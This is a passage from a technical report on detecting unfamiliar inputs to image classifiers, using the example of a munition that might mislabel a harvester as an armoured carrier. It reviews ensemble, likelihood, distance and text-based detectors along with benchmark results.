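A mathematical argument also casts doubt on disagreement as a sign of an unfamiliar input. In *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024) studied simplified networks in which only the last layer learns. They proved that an infinitely large ensemble of these networks makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide network. Disagreement within such an ensemble therefore measures how far a member's prediction is from that of the infinitely wide network, rather than how little the training data reveals about an object.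 In their experiments, real networks followed this pattern less closely.

The newest evidence is more favorable to ensembles. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) divides the avoidable error of language models into a part that averaging several models removes and a part that remains. Its fitted curves imply that making the models ten times larger reduces the first part, which reflects disagreement between the models, by 17% to 37%, depending on the model family, and the second part, which includes the errors that all the models share, by 32% to 53%. The share of avoidable error that disagreement reveals therefore grows with model size. Munitions benefit less, because their computers can run only small models.

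### The cost on a small computer

Running five networks takes about five times the computation and memory of running one. *UfM* (2026) measured the time, energy and memory used by networks that estimate distances from camera images on an Nvidia Orin AGX, a compact computer for robots. With an ensemble of ten, estimating uncertainty took up about 90% of all three, as expected, since one network is enough to estimate distances.

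Smaller chips may not have room for an ensemble. In *TCUQ*, Lamaakal, Yahyati and colleagues (2025) tested monitors on two microcontrollers, the smaller of which had only tens of kilobytes of working memory. Several methods did not fit on the smaller one when the task was classifying CIFAR-10 images. Their own monitor runs one network and checks whether its output stays consistent over the last 16 images. It was typically 50% to 60% smaller and 30% to 45% faster than ensembles and another multi-output method. But a munition that labelled the harvester an armoured carrier in every frame would pass much of this check.

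For a munition with a better computer, time is unlikely to be the obstacle. If one network takes 20 milliseconds per image, running five in succession takes 100. A munition that circles for half an hour has time for that, and it could save energy by running the other four only when the first identifies a target. A missile flying at 250 metres per second would travel 25 metres in those 100 milliseconds, which matters only very close to the target.

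It is less certain that the extra computation improves detection. In the benchmarks published with *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), a software library, ensembles needed four times the computation of a single network. Their miss rate was lower than the single network's on one dataset (80% versus 83%) but higher on another (87% versus 83%).

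## Density and distance methods, and a model that preferred the wrong dataset

Confidence scores and ensembles both start from a classifier's answer. Engineers can instead estimate how probable the image itself is. They train a generative model, which learns the patterns in the training images well enough to produce new images, and have the munition flag any image to which the model assigns a low probability. Christopher Bishop proposed detecting unfamiliar inputs this way in 1994. The method is appealing because nobody has to label the images or guess what the unfamiliar objects will look like.

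The model gives each image a probability density, which is probability per unit of volume in a space with one dimension for every colour value. Researchers call this density the image's likelihood. Training raises the likelihood of the training images. Since the total probability is fixed at 1, one would expect the likelihood of all other images, including those of harvesters, to fall.

### House numbers that scored higher than the training photographs

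Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested this expectation on three types of generative model. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds it. Glow, a normalizing flow, uses a reversible function *g* to turn an image into numbers that should follow a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve. Its log-likelihood is

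$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z(g(x)) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial g}{\partial x}\right|$$

where the last term corrects for how much *g* stretches or squeezes the space around *x*.

When Nalisnick and colleagues trained these models on CIFAR-10, all three assigned a higher likelihood to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own images of animals and vehicles. The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the likelihood divided by the number of colour values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher likelihood.

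| Training images | New images of the same kind | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 | 2.389 (house numbers) |
| Fashion-MNIST, pictures of clothing | 2.958 | 1.833 (handwritten digits) |

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values. A gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits per image, so an average house-number image had a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times that of an average photograph.

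The problem also appeared with other datasets. A Glow model trained on celebrity faces gave house numbers a higher likelihood than the faces, and one trained on ImageNet gave house numbers and both CIFAR collections a higher likelihood than ImageNet photographs. Averaging five Glow models made almost no difference, and stopping training earlier would not have helped either.

A munition that instead flagged images with a high likelihood would miss some unfamiliar images. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on house numbers, the model gave CIFAR-10 photographs a lower likelihood than house numbers, so this rule would not flag the photographs.

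### Why the densest point is not a typical one

A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything that looks like a house number, even though it gives house numbers a high likelihood. A standard Gaussian distribution in 3,072 dimensions shows how this is possible. Each coordinate is an independent random number with mean 0 and variance 1, and the density depends only on the distance *r* from the centre:

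$$p(x) = (2\pi)^{-1536}\, e^{-r^2/2}$$

The density is highest at the centre, where *r* is 0. But *r*² is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1, so *r* is almost always close to √3072, or about 55. The density at √3072 units is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times lower than at the centre, but there is so much more space around that distance that more than 99.9% of samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre.

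If the centre stands for a plain grey image, nearly every sample is grey covered in static, and a plain grey image practically never occurs. The region that contains nearly all the samples is called the typical set. In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) suggested that images of house numbers, like the grey image, have a high density but lie outside the typical set.

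*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross and colleagues, 2024) describes another way a region can have high density but low probability. Suppose a model in three dimensions puts 99.9% of its probability on a flat patch and 0.1% on a distant thread. Both are 0.0001 units thick, and the patch is about 1 unit across. The thread has so little volume that its density is about ten times that of the patch, yet only one sample in a thousand comes from it. Simple images can vary in fewer ways than complex ones, so the region they occupy is more like the thread.

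Researchers disagree about whether such results mean that the models are faulty. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, blame errors in the models' estimates. They assume that no image could belong to both datasets, so the true CIFAR-10 density of a house number would be zero and any high figure would be a mistake. But Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs would make their density positive everywhere. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, also doubt that a failed likelihood test proves that a model fits badly. The dispute matters to developers because a better model would help only if estimation error is the main cause.

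### Simple pictures and neighbouring pixels

These arguments explain how an unfamiliar image can have a high likelihood, but not why house numbers in particular do. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, found that the simplest images get the highest likelihoods. When they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until only a single colour remained, the likelihood rose at each step. They also compressed images from a dozen datasets with ordinary file-compression software. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between compressed size and likelihood was stronger than −0.9, so the compressor alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the generative model.

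Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020), in *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, traced this to what flows learn. Each layer of a typical flow hides some pixels and predicts them from the others, and accurate predictions raise the likelihood the flow assigns to the image. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours, so a flow can predict well without learning anything about objects. A flow they trained only on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits just as accurately. Flows can tell two datasets apart if engineers explicitly train them to, but ordinary training doesn't require it.

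For the munition, the background could therefore matter more than the vehicle. A harvester on smooth stubble might get a higher likelihood than a tank among trees, because stubble is easier to predict than foliage.

Newer generative models have the same weakness. *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) confirms the bias towards simple images in rectified flows, a recent design. It notes that earlier work found the same bias in diffusion models, the type behind many image generators. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports that a diffusion model can fail catastrophically as a detector. In that paper's tests of flows trained on faces, model quality was not strongly associated with how well the model detected CIFAR-10 images.

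### Repairs to the likelihood score

The typicality test flags images whose likelihood is too high as well as those whose likelihood is too low. It computes the average negative log-likelihood of a batch of *M* images and compares it with the average *H* for the training images:

$$\left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - H\right| > \varepsilon$$

Engineers set ε using familiar images that they kept out of training. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a false alarm rate of 1%, Nalisnick and colleagues flagged 42% of two-image batches of house numbers and all ten-image batches. But even with 150 images per batch, the test flagged only about 20% of batches from CIFAR-100, whose images look much more like those in CIFAR-10. When they trained Glow on faces, the likelihoods of faces and CIFAR images overlapped so closely that no threshold could reliably separate them.

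Kirichenko and colleagues object that in most applications, inputs do not arrive in batches that are entirely familiar or entirely unfamiliar. A circling munition could at least collect ten frames of the same harvester. But the threshold assumes ten independent images. Ten frames of a tank on bare ground would all be unusually simple in the same way, so they might cause a false alarm. *Testing for Typicality with Respect to an Ensemble of Learned Distributions* (2020) adds that a learned model's typical set often overlaps little with that of the real data, even in artificial examples where the correct model was available.

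Another repair compares two likelihoods. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, assume that an image consists of a background and a meaningful part, and that the background dominates its likelihood. They train a second model on copies of the training images in which they have randomly changed some of the pixel values, typically 10% to 20%. This damages the objects but leaves the overall background statistics. The score is

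$$\log \frac{p_{\text{normal}}(x)}{p_{\text{background}}(x)}$$

and a low value suggests an unfamiliar image. If both models describe the background equally well, its contribution cancels out. The AUROC for detecting house numbers with a model trained on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.095 to 0.93.

Ren and colleagues also tested the ratio on DNA from bacteria that scientists discovered after those in the training data. The ratio raised the AUROC only from 0.626 to 0.755, and new bacteria were harder to detect if they were closely related to known ones. The harvester is near-OOD too, so this result is a better guide to it than the house-number result. As with ODIN, the settings came from tests on unfamiliar examples, in this case other bacteria.

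Serrà and colleagues correct for complexity directly. They subtract an image's compressed size from its negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension, so that a simple image no longer benefits from being simple. The AUROC figures below are for Glow trained on CIFAR-10:

| Unfamiliar images | Likelihood alone | With complexity correction |
|---|---|---|
| Single colours | 0.024 | 1.000 |
| House numbers | 0.083 | 0.950 |
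| Traffic signs | 0.609 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.582 | 0.736 |

With a version of PixelCNN, the figure for CIFAR-100 rose only from 0.526 to 0.535. The correction can also make a working detector worse. *Out-of-distribution Detection via Frequency-regularized Generative Models* (2022) reports tests of an autoencoder trained on clothing. The correction raised the AUROC for handwritten digits from 0.165 to 0.932, but lowered it for photographs of scenes from a perfect 1.000 to 0.508, close to chance.

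Kamkari and colleagues keep the likelihood and add a second test. They use the trained model to estimate how many independent directions an image could vary in, and accept the image only if both this number and the likelihood are high enough. The second test rejects images on the "thread" in the earlier example. But it might not help with a harvester in a field, which is probably about as complex as a carrier in a field.

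### Why a perfect density model would not be enough

Le Lan and Dinh consider a generative model that makes no errors. They argue that even its density depends on how engineers choose to describe an object, though whether the object is unusual should not.

Suppose a detector uses only a vehicle's length. In the training data, 80% of vehicles are between 6 and 8 metres long, and 20% are between 8 and 12 metres, spread evenly within each range. The density is 0.4 per metre for the shorter vehicles and 0.05 per metre for the longer ones, so the longer ones look unusual. Now suppose the same vehicles are measured on a scale that can be converted back to metres but stretches the first range to 8 units and shrinks the second to 1 unit. The densities become 0.1 and 0.2 per unit, so the shorter vehicles look unusual instead.

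The general rule for a reversible new description *y* = φ(*x*) is

$$p_Y(y) = \frac{p_X(x)}{\left|\det \partial\varphi/\partial x\right|}$$

Stretching the space around an image lowers its density, and squeezing raises it. Le Lan and Dinh proved that under mild conditions, engineers could find a description that gives every image any density they like. They also proved that even if the overall distribution stays fixed, with the data following the same Gaussian before and after, some reversible change of description swaps the densities of a chosen normal image and a chosen abnormal one. Typicality tests fail in the same way because they use the same densities.

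The choice of description matters in practice because camera software stretches some brightness levels and squeezes others, and its designers do not choose those settings to help detect unfamiliar vehicles. Le Lan and Dinh made an image in which about one pixel in a thousand is white and nearly all the others are shades of black. Most people would pick out the white pixels as odd. But the white pixels all have nearly the same colour values, while the black ones are spread over a thousand times as much colour space, so both have the same density. A detector using the exact density would flag only a few dark grey pixels that are hard to see.

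Density methods can still succeed under these proofs, but their success depends on an assumption about which differences matter, and more data will not supply that assumption. A ratio of two densities does not depend on how the inputs are described, because the stretching affects both densities equally. However, engineers must then choose the second density, which requires guessing what the unfamiliar objects will be like. Zhang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, proving that no method can guarantee better results than chance without assumptions about which unfamiliar inputs are relevant.

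This limits what a legal rule can require. No detector can guarantee that it will detect "unfamiliar objects" of every kind, but a state could test whether a weapon meets a narrower requirement to detect farm machinery, buses and construction vehicles.

A recent fix suggests that comparing new images with known ones may be more useful than the density itself. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim (2026) stores a bank of familiar images and disturbs each new image before passing it to a flow, more strongly the less it resembles those in the bank. The disturbed unfamiliar images then tend to get lower likelihoods than familiar ones. The method worked even when Kim gave the flow meaningless noise instead of the image, so its success presumably came mostly from the comparison with the bank.

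### Distances between features

Distance methods make such comparisons inside the munition's own classifier. The classifier's last hidden layer turns each image into a list of numbers, called features, from which the network computes the logits. Engineers record the features of the training images, and the munition flags a new image if its features are too far from the recorded ones.

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how much each feature normally varies. Engineers compute the average features μ of each class *c*, and one covariance matrix Σ that records how the features vary and move together within classes. For an image with features *f*(*x*), the score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

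$$D^2(x) = \min_c\, (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

Suppose the munition uses two uncorrelated features. Armoured carriers average 10 on both, with a standard deviation of 4 on the first and 1 on the second. An image with features (16, 10) is 6 units from the average, or 1.5 standard deviations. An image with features (10, 14) is closer, at 4 units, but it is more suspicious because that is 4 standard deviations.

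The formula assumes that every class forms a single cloud of the same shape. Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues (2026) note in *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* that this may not hold in deep networks. If half the training carriers stood on snow and half on grass, their features might form two clouds with a gap between them. The class average would lie in that gap, and an unfamiliar object whose features matched the average would have a distance of zero.

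Nearest-neighbour detectors avoid this assumption. They store the features of individual training images and measure the distance from a new image to the closest few. An object between the two clouds would be far from every stored image, so the munition would flag it. But these detectors need more storage, and finding the closest images takes time. With 768 features per image and four bytes per number, 100,000 training images take up about 300 megabytes, compared with about 2.4 megabytes for the averages and covariance matrix of three classes.

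Yahiaoui and colleagues propose a compromise that divides the training images of each class into groups and records the lowest and highest value of each monitored quantity in every group. In one version, an input's score is the number of its quantities that fall outside the ranges of the best-fitting group. Storing these ranges takes less space than storing every image.

Results for distance methods vary widely with the task. In tests by Ren and colleagues, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.942 for telling handwritten digits from clothing, but only 0.525 for telling new bacteria from known ones. They suggest this is because the two groups of bacteria belong to the same family tree, whereas digits and clothing look quite different.

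### When a harvester has the features of a carrier

Every distance method depends on the classifier giving unfamiliar objects different features from familiar ones, and training does not ensure this. The munition's network learned to distinguish tanks, carriers and lorries. Suppose it did so with features for a boxy hull, a long tube and an open cargo bed:

| Object | Boxy hull | Long tube | Cargo bed |
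|---|---|---|---|
| Average tank | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Average carrier | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Average lorry | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| Harvester | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

A person would recognise the harvester by the wide cutting header at the front and the large glass cab. None of the training vehicles has a header, so detecting headers would not have reduced the network's errors, and it did not learn to do so. The harvester therefore gets the same feature values as an average carrier. Its Mahalanobis distance is zero, its nearest neighbours are carriers, and every value is within the normal range. A different threshold would not help, because any score computed from these features is the same for the harvester and the average carrier.

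*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) calls this feature collapse. To prevent it, the paper constrains the network so that images that differ must also have different features. In mathematical terms, for any two images *x* and *x′*,

$$L_1\,\lVert x-x'\rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert \;\le\; L_2\,\lVert x-x'\rVert$$

The lower limit keeps the harvester's features apart from those of any carrier whose image differs from the harvester's, while the upper limit keeps the network smooth enough to generalise. With this constraint, the method distinguished house numbers from CIFAR-10 images better than other detectors that run a single network once. But the constraint applies to all differences between images, including shadows and mud, so a detector might still not reliably distinguish a harvester from a carrier in unusual light.

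Ordinary training tends to discard differences between images. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes earlier work showing that as training continues, the features of all images in a class converge on a single point. With three classes, the points form a triangle, so the training images end up close to a flat plane however many features the network has. The loss is particularly severe if all the training images come from one narrow domain, and aerial pictures of military vehicles could well be one.

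*Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) tested whether tighter clusters make outsiders easier to detect by adding a penalty that pulls each image's features towards its class average. Detection got worse. The Mahalanobis distance worked better when applied to features from several scales of the network. Earlier layers have discarded less of the image, so some trace of the harvester's header may survive there.

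### Comparing an image with words

Developers can also take features from a network trained on much broader data. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures and captions from the internet. One part turns an image into a list of numbers, another does the same for text, and training brought the lists for matching images and captions close together. Since captions mention both combine harvesters and armoured carriers, training favoured features that distinguish them.

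Engineers build a detector by writing a short description of each class, such as "an aerial photo of a tank". The software measures the similarity between the image and each description, usually as the cosine of the angle between the lists of numbers that represent them, and converts the similarities into percentages with softmax. It flags the image if no description fits well enough. Some versions add descriptions of objects outside the known classes and flag the image if one of these fits better.

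Suppose the harvester's similarity is 0.23 to "tank", 0.25 to "armoured carrier" and 0.22 to "lorry". If the software multiplies these by 100 and applies softmax, it gets 11%, 84% and 4%, the same percentages that the munition's original classifier produced. If the engineers add "combine harvester", with a similarity of 0.31, that description gets 99.7% and the munition can hold fire.

The improvement depends on having the right word in the list. Adding a word is much easier than collecting thousands of aerial images, so text-based detectors are promising for objects that developers can name but have few pictures of. Engineers could include the names of every common civilian vehicle. But a longer list also makes a real carrier under netting more likely to match "haystack" better than "armoured carrier", which would be a false alarm.

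CLIP also has its own training distribution. Pictures on the internet mostly show harvesters from the ground in daylight, while the munition's thermal camera may view one from 500 metres up. The similarities could then be unreliable for every description, including the correct one. Developers would have to test such a detector on images from the munition's own camera before relying on it.

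## What benchmarks show about missed and false alarms

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on networks and images of their own choosing, so the published figures are hard to compare. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) charted the test sets of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent pattern. Some earlier papers had also tuned a detector's settings on the test images. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a shared benchmark for about 40 methods, with fixed test sets and separate images for tuning.

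### Near-OOD and far-OOD on ImageNet

In the largest test, a network trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes receives 45,000 new photographs of those classes, mixed with photographs of other things. The near-OOD images come from SSB-hard, which has 49,000 photographs in 980 other categories, and NINCO, which has 5,879 hand-picked photographs. The far-OOD images show plants, textures and various everyday subjects.

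The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), called images near-OOD if they differed from the training images only in content, and far-OOD if they also differed obviously in style or setting. Zhang and colleagues found it hard to sort image collections by resemblance to ImageNet because its classes are so varied, so they sorted them by how badly detectors performed. On ImageNet, near-OOD therefore means little more than that 2023 detectors performed badly on the images, and engineers could not tell from a photograph of a harvester whether it is near-OOD or far-OOD.

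The table gives the AUROC of six detectors on ResNet-50, a widely used network. ReAct and ASH simplify the network's internal activity before computing an energy score.

| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| ReAct | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| ASH | 0.78 | 0.96 |

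Between the introduction of softmax confidence in 2016 and ASH in 2023, the best far-OOD result improved by about 0.10, but the best near-OOD result improved by only 0.02. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images. Training the network on artificially varied photographs raised ASH's near-OOD result to 0.82, the best of any combination they tried.

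An AUROC of 0.78 would correspond to a miss rate of about 70% at the usual threshold, and 0.96 to about 20%, if the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images followed bell curves of equal width. Measured miss rates are of similar size. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* reports an average above 60% for softmax confidence, energy and two similar scores across 14 ImageNet networks.

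No detector did best in every test. Nearest neighbours had a near-OOD AUROC of 0.91 on CIFAR-10, better than any other method that leaves the network unchanged, but on ImageNet it did worse than plain softmax confidence. ASH scored 0.75 on CIFAR-10, against 0.88 for softmax confidence. ASH and ReAct also lost much of their advantage when Zhang and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with vision transformers, a newer type of network. The munition's developers could not simply pick the top-ranked detector, because the ranking might be different for their own network and images.

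Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder version of the test, in which the familiar images included blurred and noisy photographs, drawings, and newly collected pictures of the known classes. A good detector should accept all of these, because they still show objects the network was trained to recognize. The near-OOD AUROC of softmax confidence fell from 0.76 to 0.61, and most other detectors lost more than 0.10. A munition with such a detector would probably flag many tanks only because they were in smoke or poor light.

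### Cleaner test images

Part of the reported miss rate came from mistakes in the test sets. Bitterwolf, Mueller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) inspected samples from popular sets of images meant to be unfamiliar to models trained on ImageNet, and found photographs of ImageNet objects among them. A detector that correctly accepts such a photograph is scored as missing an unfamiliar input. They built a cleaner test set, NINCO, and checked every image in it.

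In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) tested 21 detectors on eleven popular image collections, using EVA02-L, a more accurate network than ResNet-50. The best detector's miss rate on each collection averaged 23% across the eleven. On images from the same collections that Bitterwolf's team had cleaned, the miss rate was 12%. The mix of images differs, so the comparison is rough, but older benchmarks probably made detectors look worse than they were.

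### A test made from ImageNet's own errors

Rozumnyi and colleagues then built a much harder test, Fi-ImageNet-1k. Other benchmarks take their unfamiliar images from other sources, so a detector can exploit differences in photographic style. Fi-ImageNet-1k takes them from ImageNet. When an earlier project relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, its annotators left 2,597 without a class because no class fitted or they were uncertain.

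Two trained annotators examined each of these images separately. They had a description written by a language model, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, and lists of ImageNet classes that looked similar to the labeled class or that people often confused with it. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they kept a verdict only if all three agreed. One image labeled "electric ray" showed a Denison barb, an aquarium fish for which ImageNet has no class.

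The annotators confirmed 655 images as unfamiliar, covering 522 kinds of object. Another 962 turned out to contain an ImageNet object. The annotators could not decide whether the remaining 980 (38%) were unfamiliar, even though they had a search engine and did not face a weapon operator's time pressure.

The table shows the lowest miss rate that any of the 21 detectors achieved with EVA02-L, at a false alarm rate of 5%.

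| Unfamiliar images | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| Plants (far-OOD) | 1% |
| Everyday subjects (far-OOD) | 6% |
| Textures (far-OOD) | 21% |
| NINCO (near-OOD) | 17% |
| SSB-hard (near-OOD) | 33% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65% |

These figures are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best detector for each row after seeing the results. The last figure is based on only 655 images, so it has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, which is far too small to explain the gap.

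Larger networks helped only a little. The lowest miss rate on Fi-ImageNet-1k was 80% for ResNet-50 and 64% for DINOv3-7B. DINOv3-7B has about 260 times as many parameters as ResNet-50 and would not fit on a small munition's computer.

Each of the 655 images had already passed a human check with the wrong label, so they are not a fair sample of unfamiliar objects. The result is a poor guide to how often a detector would miss a flock of sheep. It is more relevant to objects that people also mistake for something else, such as a harvester that a gunner takes for a tank.

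The same benchmark also tests the idea of comparing images with words. Rozumnyi and colleagues gave eight models of the CLIP type the names of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, plus a list of other things an image might show. The quality of the second list made a large difference:

| List of other objects | Average miss rate | Lowest miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 72% |
| 5,000 words from a dictionary database | 75% | 69% |
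| About 19,600 close relatives of the known classes, suggested by a language model | 59% | 51% |
| The correct names of the 522 unfamiliar objects | 14% | 6% |

The dictionary words helped little because the method selected words as far as possible from the known classes, while the unfamiliar objects were close to those classes. The detector in the last row could not be used in practice, because nobody would have the correct names in advance. But its result shows that the models had learned to tell most of these objects apart and lacked only the right words. This is encouraging for the munition, because far fewer kinds of vehicle appear on farmland than kinds of object in photographs, and a developer could list most of those vehicles.

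### Objects in boxes

A targeting system scans a scene, draws a box around each object it finds, and labels the box, rather than receiving a separate photograph of each object. In *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection*, Lee, Park and Kang (2026) tested OOD detectors on this task with two recognition models, one trained on everyday photographs and the other on pictures from car cameras. They ran both models on photographs from two other collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. These photographs contained no object of any class the models were trained to recognize, so every label was wrong.

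The paper's method, PLUM, measures how far the features inside a box are from the average features of the known classes. It then ranks that distance only against the distances for familiar boxes of similar size, and treats boxes that touch the edge of the picture separately. The table compares the miss rates of PLUM and softmax confidence at a false alarm rate of 5%.

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Softmax confidence | PLUM |
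|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | MS-COCO | 72% | 44% |
| Everyday photographs | OpenImages | 75% | 29% |
| Car-camera pictures | MS-COCO | 81% | 24% |
| Car-camera pictures | OpenImages | 79% | 14% |

The separate ranking by size matters because error rates under a single threshold can vary widely between boxes. When Lee and colleagues applied one threshold to the distances of all boxes from the car-camera model, the false alarm rate was 5% overall but ranged from 0% to 37% depending on a box's size and position. Small boxes and boxes at the edge of the picture caused most of the false alarms, while large boxes on zebras and a pizza were accepted as familiar. A munition with one threshold might flag distant tanks as unfamiliar and accept a harvester that fills the frame. PLUM kept the false alarm rate between 3% and 6% for every kind of box.

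PLUM still accepted a zebra labelled as a horse, an error similar to accepting a harvester labelled as an armoured carrier. The 29% in the table may also be too favourable, because some of PLUM's success on that pair of photograph collections came from the background. When Lee and colleagues scored boxes that contained no object, PLUM still partly separated the two collections, with an AUROC of 0.735. A detector that responded only to the objects would have scored 0.5.

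The test covers only objects that are given a bounding box. A munition would not attack an object it had not boxed, but it also would not account for that object, which could be a bus parked beside the tank it was about to hit.

### From rates to counts

Suppose the munition inspects 1,000 objects, and 50 of them are of types missing from its training data. For illustration, assume a false alarm rate of 5% and a miss rate of 40%. The monitor catches 30 of the unfamiliar objects and misses 20. It also wrongly flags about 48 of the 950 familiar ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 objects are unfamiliar, the monitor catches 6, misses 4, and wrongly flags about 50 familiar ones.

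If *u* is the share of unfamiliar objects, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{u(1-m)}{u(1-m) + (1-u)f}$$

The next table applies this formula to the illustrative rates and to some of the reported ones, all with 5% false alarms.

| Source of the miss rate | Miss rate | Missed of 50 | Correct alarms | Missed of 10 | Correct alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
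| Illustration | 40% | 20 | 39% | 4 | 11% |
| NINCO, EVA02-L | 17% | 8 | 47% | 2 | 14% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k, DINOv3-7B | 64% | 32 | 27% | 6 | 7% |
| Boxes, everyday photographs and MS-COCO, PLUM | 44% | 22 | 37% | 4 | 10% |
| The same boxes, softmax confidence | 72% | 36 | 23% | 7 | 5% |

The example's miss rate is therefore not especially pessimistic or optimistic. If the munition's model labelled half of the 20 missed objects as lorries, the munition would attack the other ten, which it labelled as tanks or carriers.

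When unfamiliar objects are rare, reducing misses does little to make alarms more trustworthy. With 10 unfamiliar objects in 1,000 and a 5% false alarm rate, even a detector that missed none would be right in only 17% of its alarms. At a 40% miss rate, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1% would raise the share of correct alarms from 11% to 38%. But making the detector less sensitive to achieve this would increase the misses.

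False alarms also take up an operator's time. In the first example, the monitor raises about 78 alarms. If the operator needs 30 seconds for each, reviewing them all takes 39 minutes, which is too long for a munition that can circle for only half an hour. That example also uses a false-alarm rate of 5%, which applies to familiar images like those engineers used to set the threshold. At the 37% that Lee and colleagues measured for one kind of box, the monitor would wrongly flag about 350 of the 950 familiar objects.

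### Detecting errors instead of unfamiliar inputs

All these figures measure how well a detector identifies unfamiliar inputs. Guérin and colleagues would instead judge a monitor by the wrong answers it stops, and they tested how much these two goals differ.

One study simulated a perfect out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, which flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar one. It tested the detector with two networks on 27 test sets, which included new classes, altered images and deliberate attacks. In most of the tests with new classes, the detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors, because those errors were on familiar images. In the tests with altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share and also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

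The share of errors that an OOD detector misses depends heavily on how common unfamiliar objects are. Suppose a model identifies 95% of familiar objects correctly. In a test with 10,000 familiar and 10,000 unfamiliar images, it makes 500 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the unfamiliar ones, so a perfect OOD detector would stop 95% of all errors. Among the munition's 1,000 objects, the model is wrong about all 50 unfamiliar ones and roughly 48 of the 950 familiar ones, so the same detector would stop only about half of the errors.

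Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors and found that the ranking depended on whether the goal was to catch the network's errors or to detect unfamiliar inputs. Outside-the-Box, which records the normal range of each feature, caught the largest share of errors but showed no such advantage in the tests for unfamiliar inputs. Engineers usually build a monitor from all the training images, but Guérin and colleagues suggest leaving out those the network gets wrong. This easy change raised the average share of errors that Outside-the-Box caught from 75% to 77%, with a statistically significant but very small loss of precision.

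Any label the model could give an object like the harvester would be wrong, so detecting unfamiliar objects and detecting errors are the same goal in that case. The argument for measuring errors is strongest in other cases, such as when the model mistakes a familiar lorry for a carrier.

### The question that a classifier's scores answer

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* accepts that detecting unfamiliar inputs can be a sensible goal, but argues that the usual scores do not measure unfamiliarity. Softmax confidence measures how sure the model is about which of its labels to choose, and distance scores measure how unusual an image's features are. Either score can be wrong about whether the object is new.

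In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then gave it pictures of dogs. The network's features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than the 0.5 expected by chance. This feature collapse occurred because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes dogs from cats.

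The opposite mistake, a false alarm, occurs when a familiar image is ambiguous. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a network's confidence in any one label is rightly low. Scores based on the network's output separated these familiar photographs from unfamiliar ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Similarly, the munition's model might have low confidence in any one label for a picture of a tank next to a lorry, and the monitor would flag the picture even though both vehicles were in the training data.

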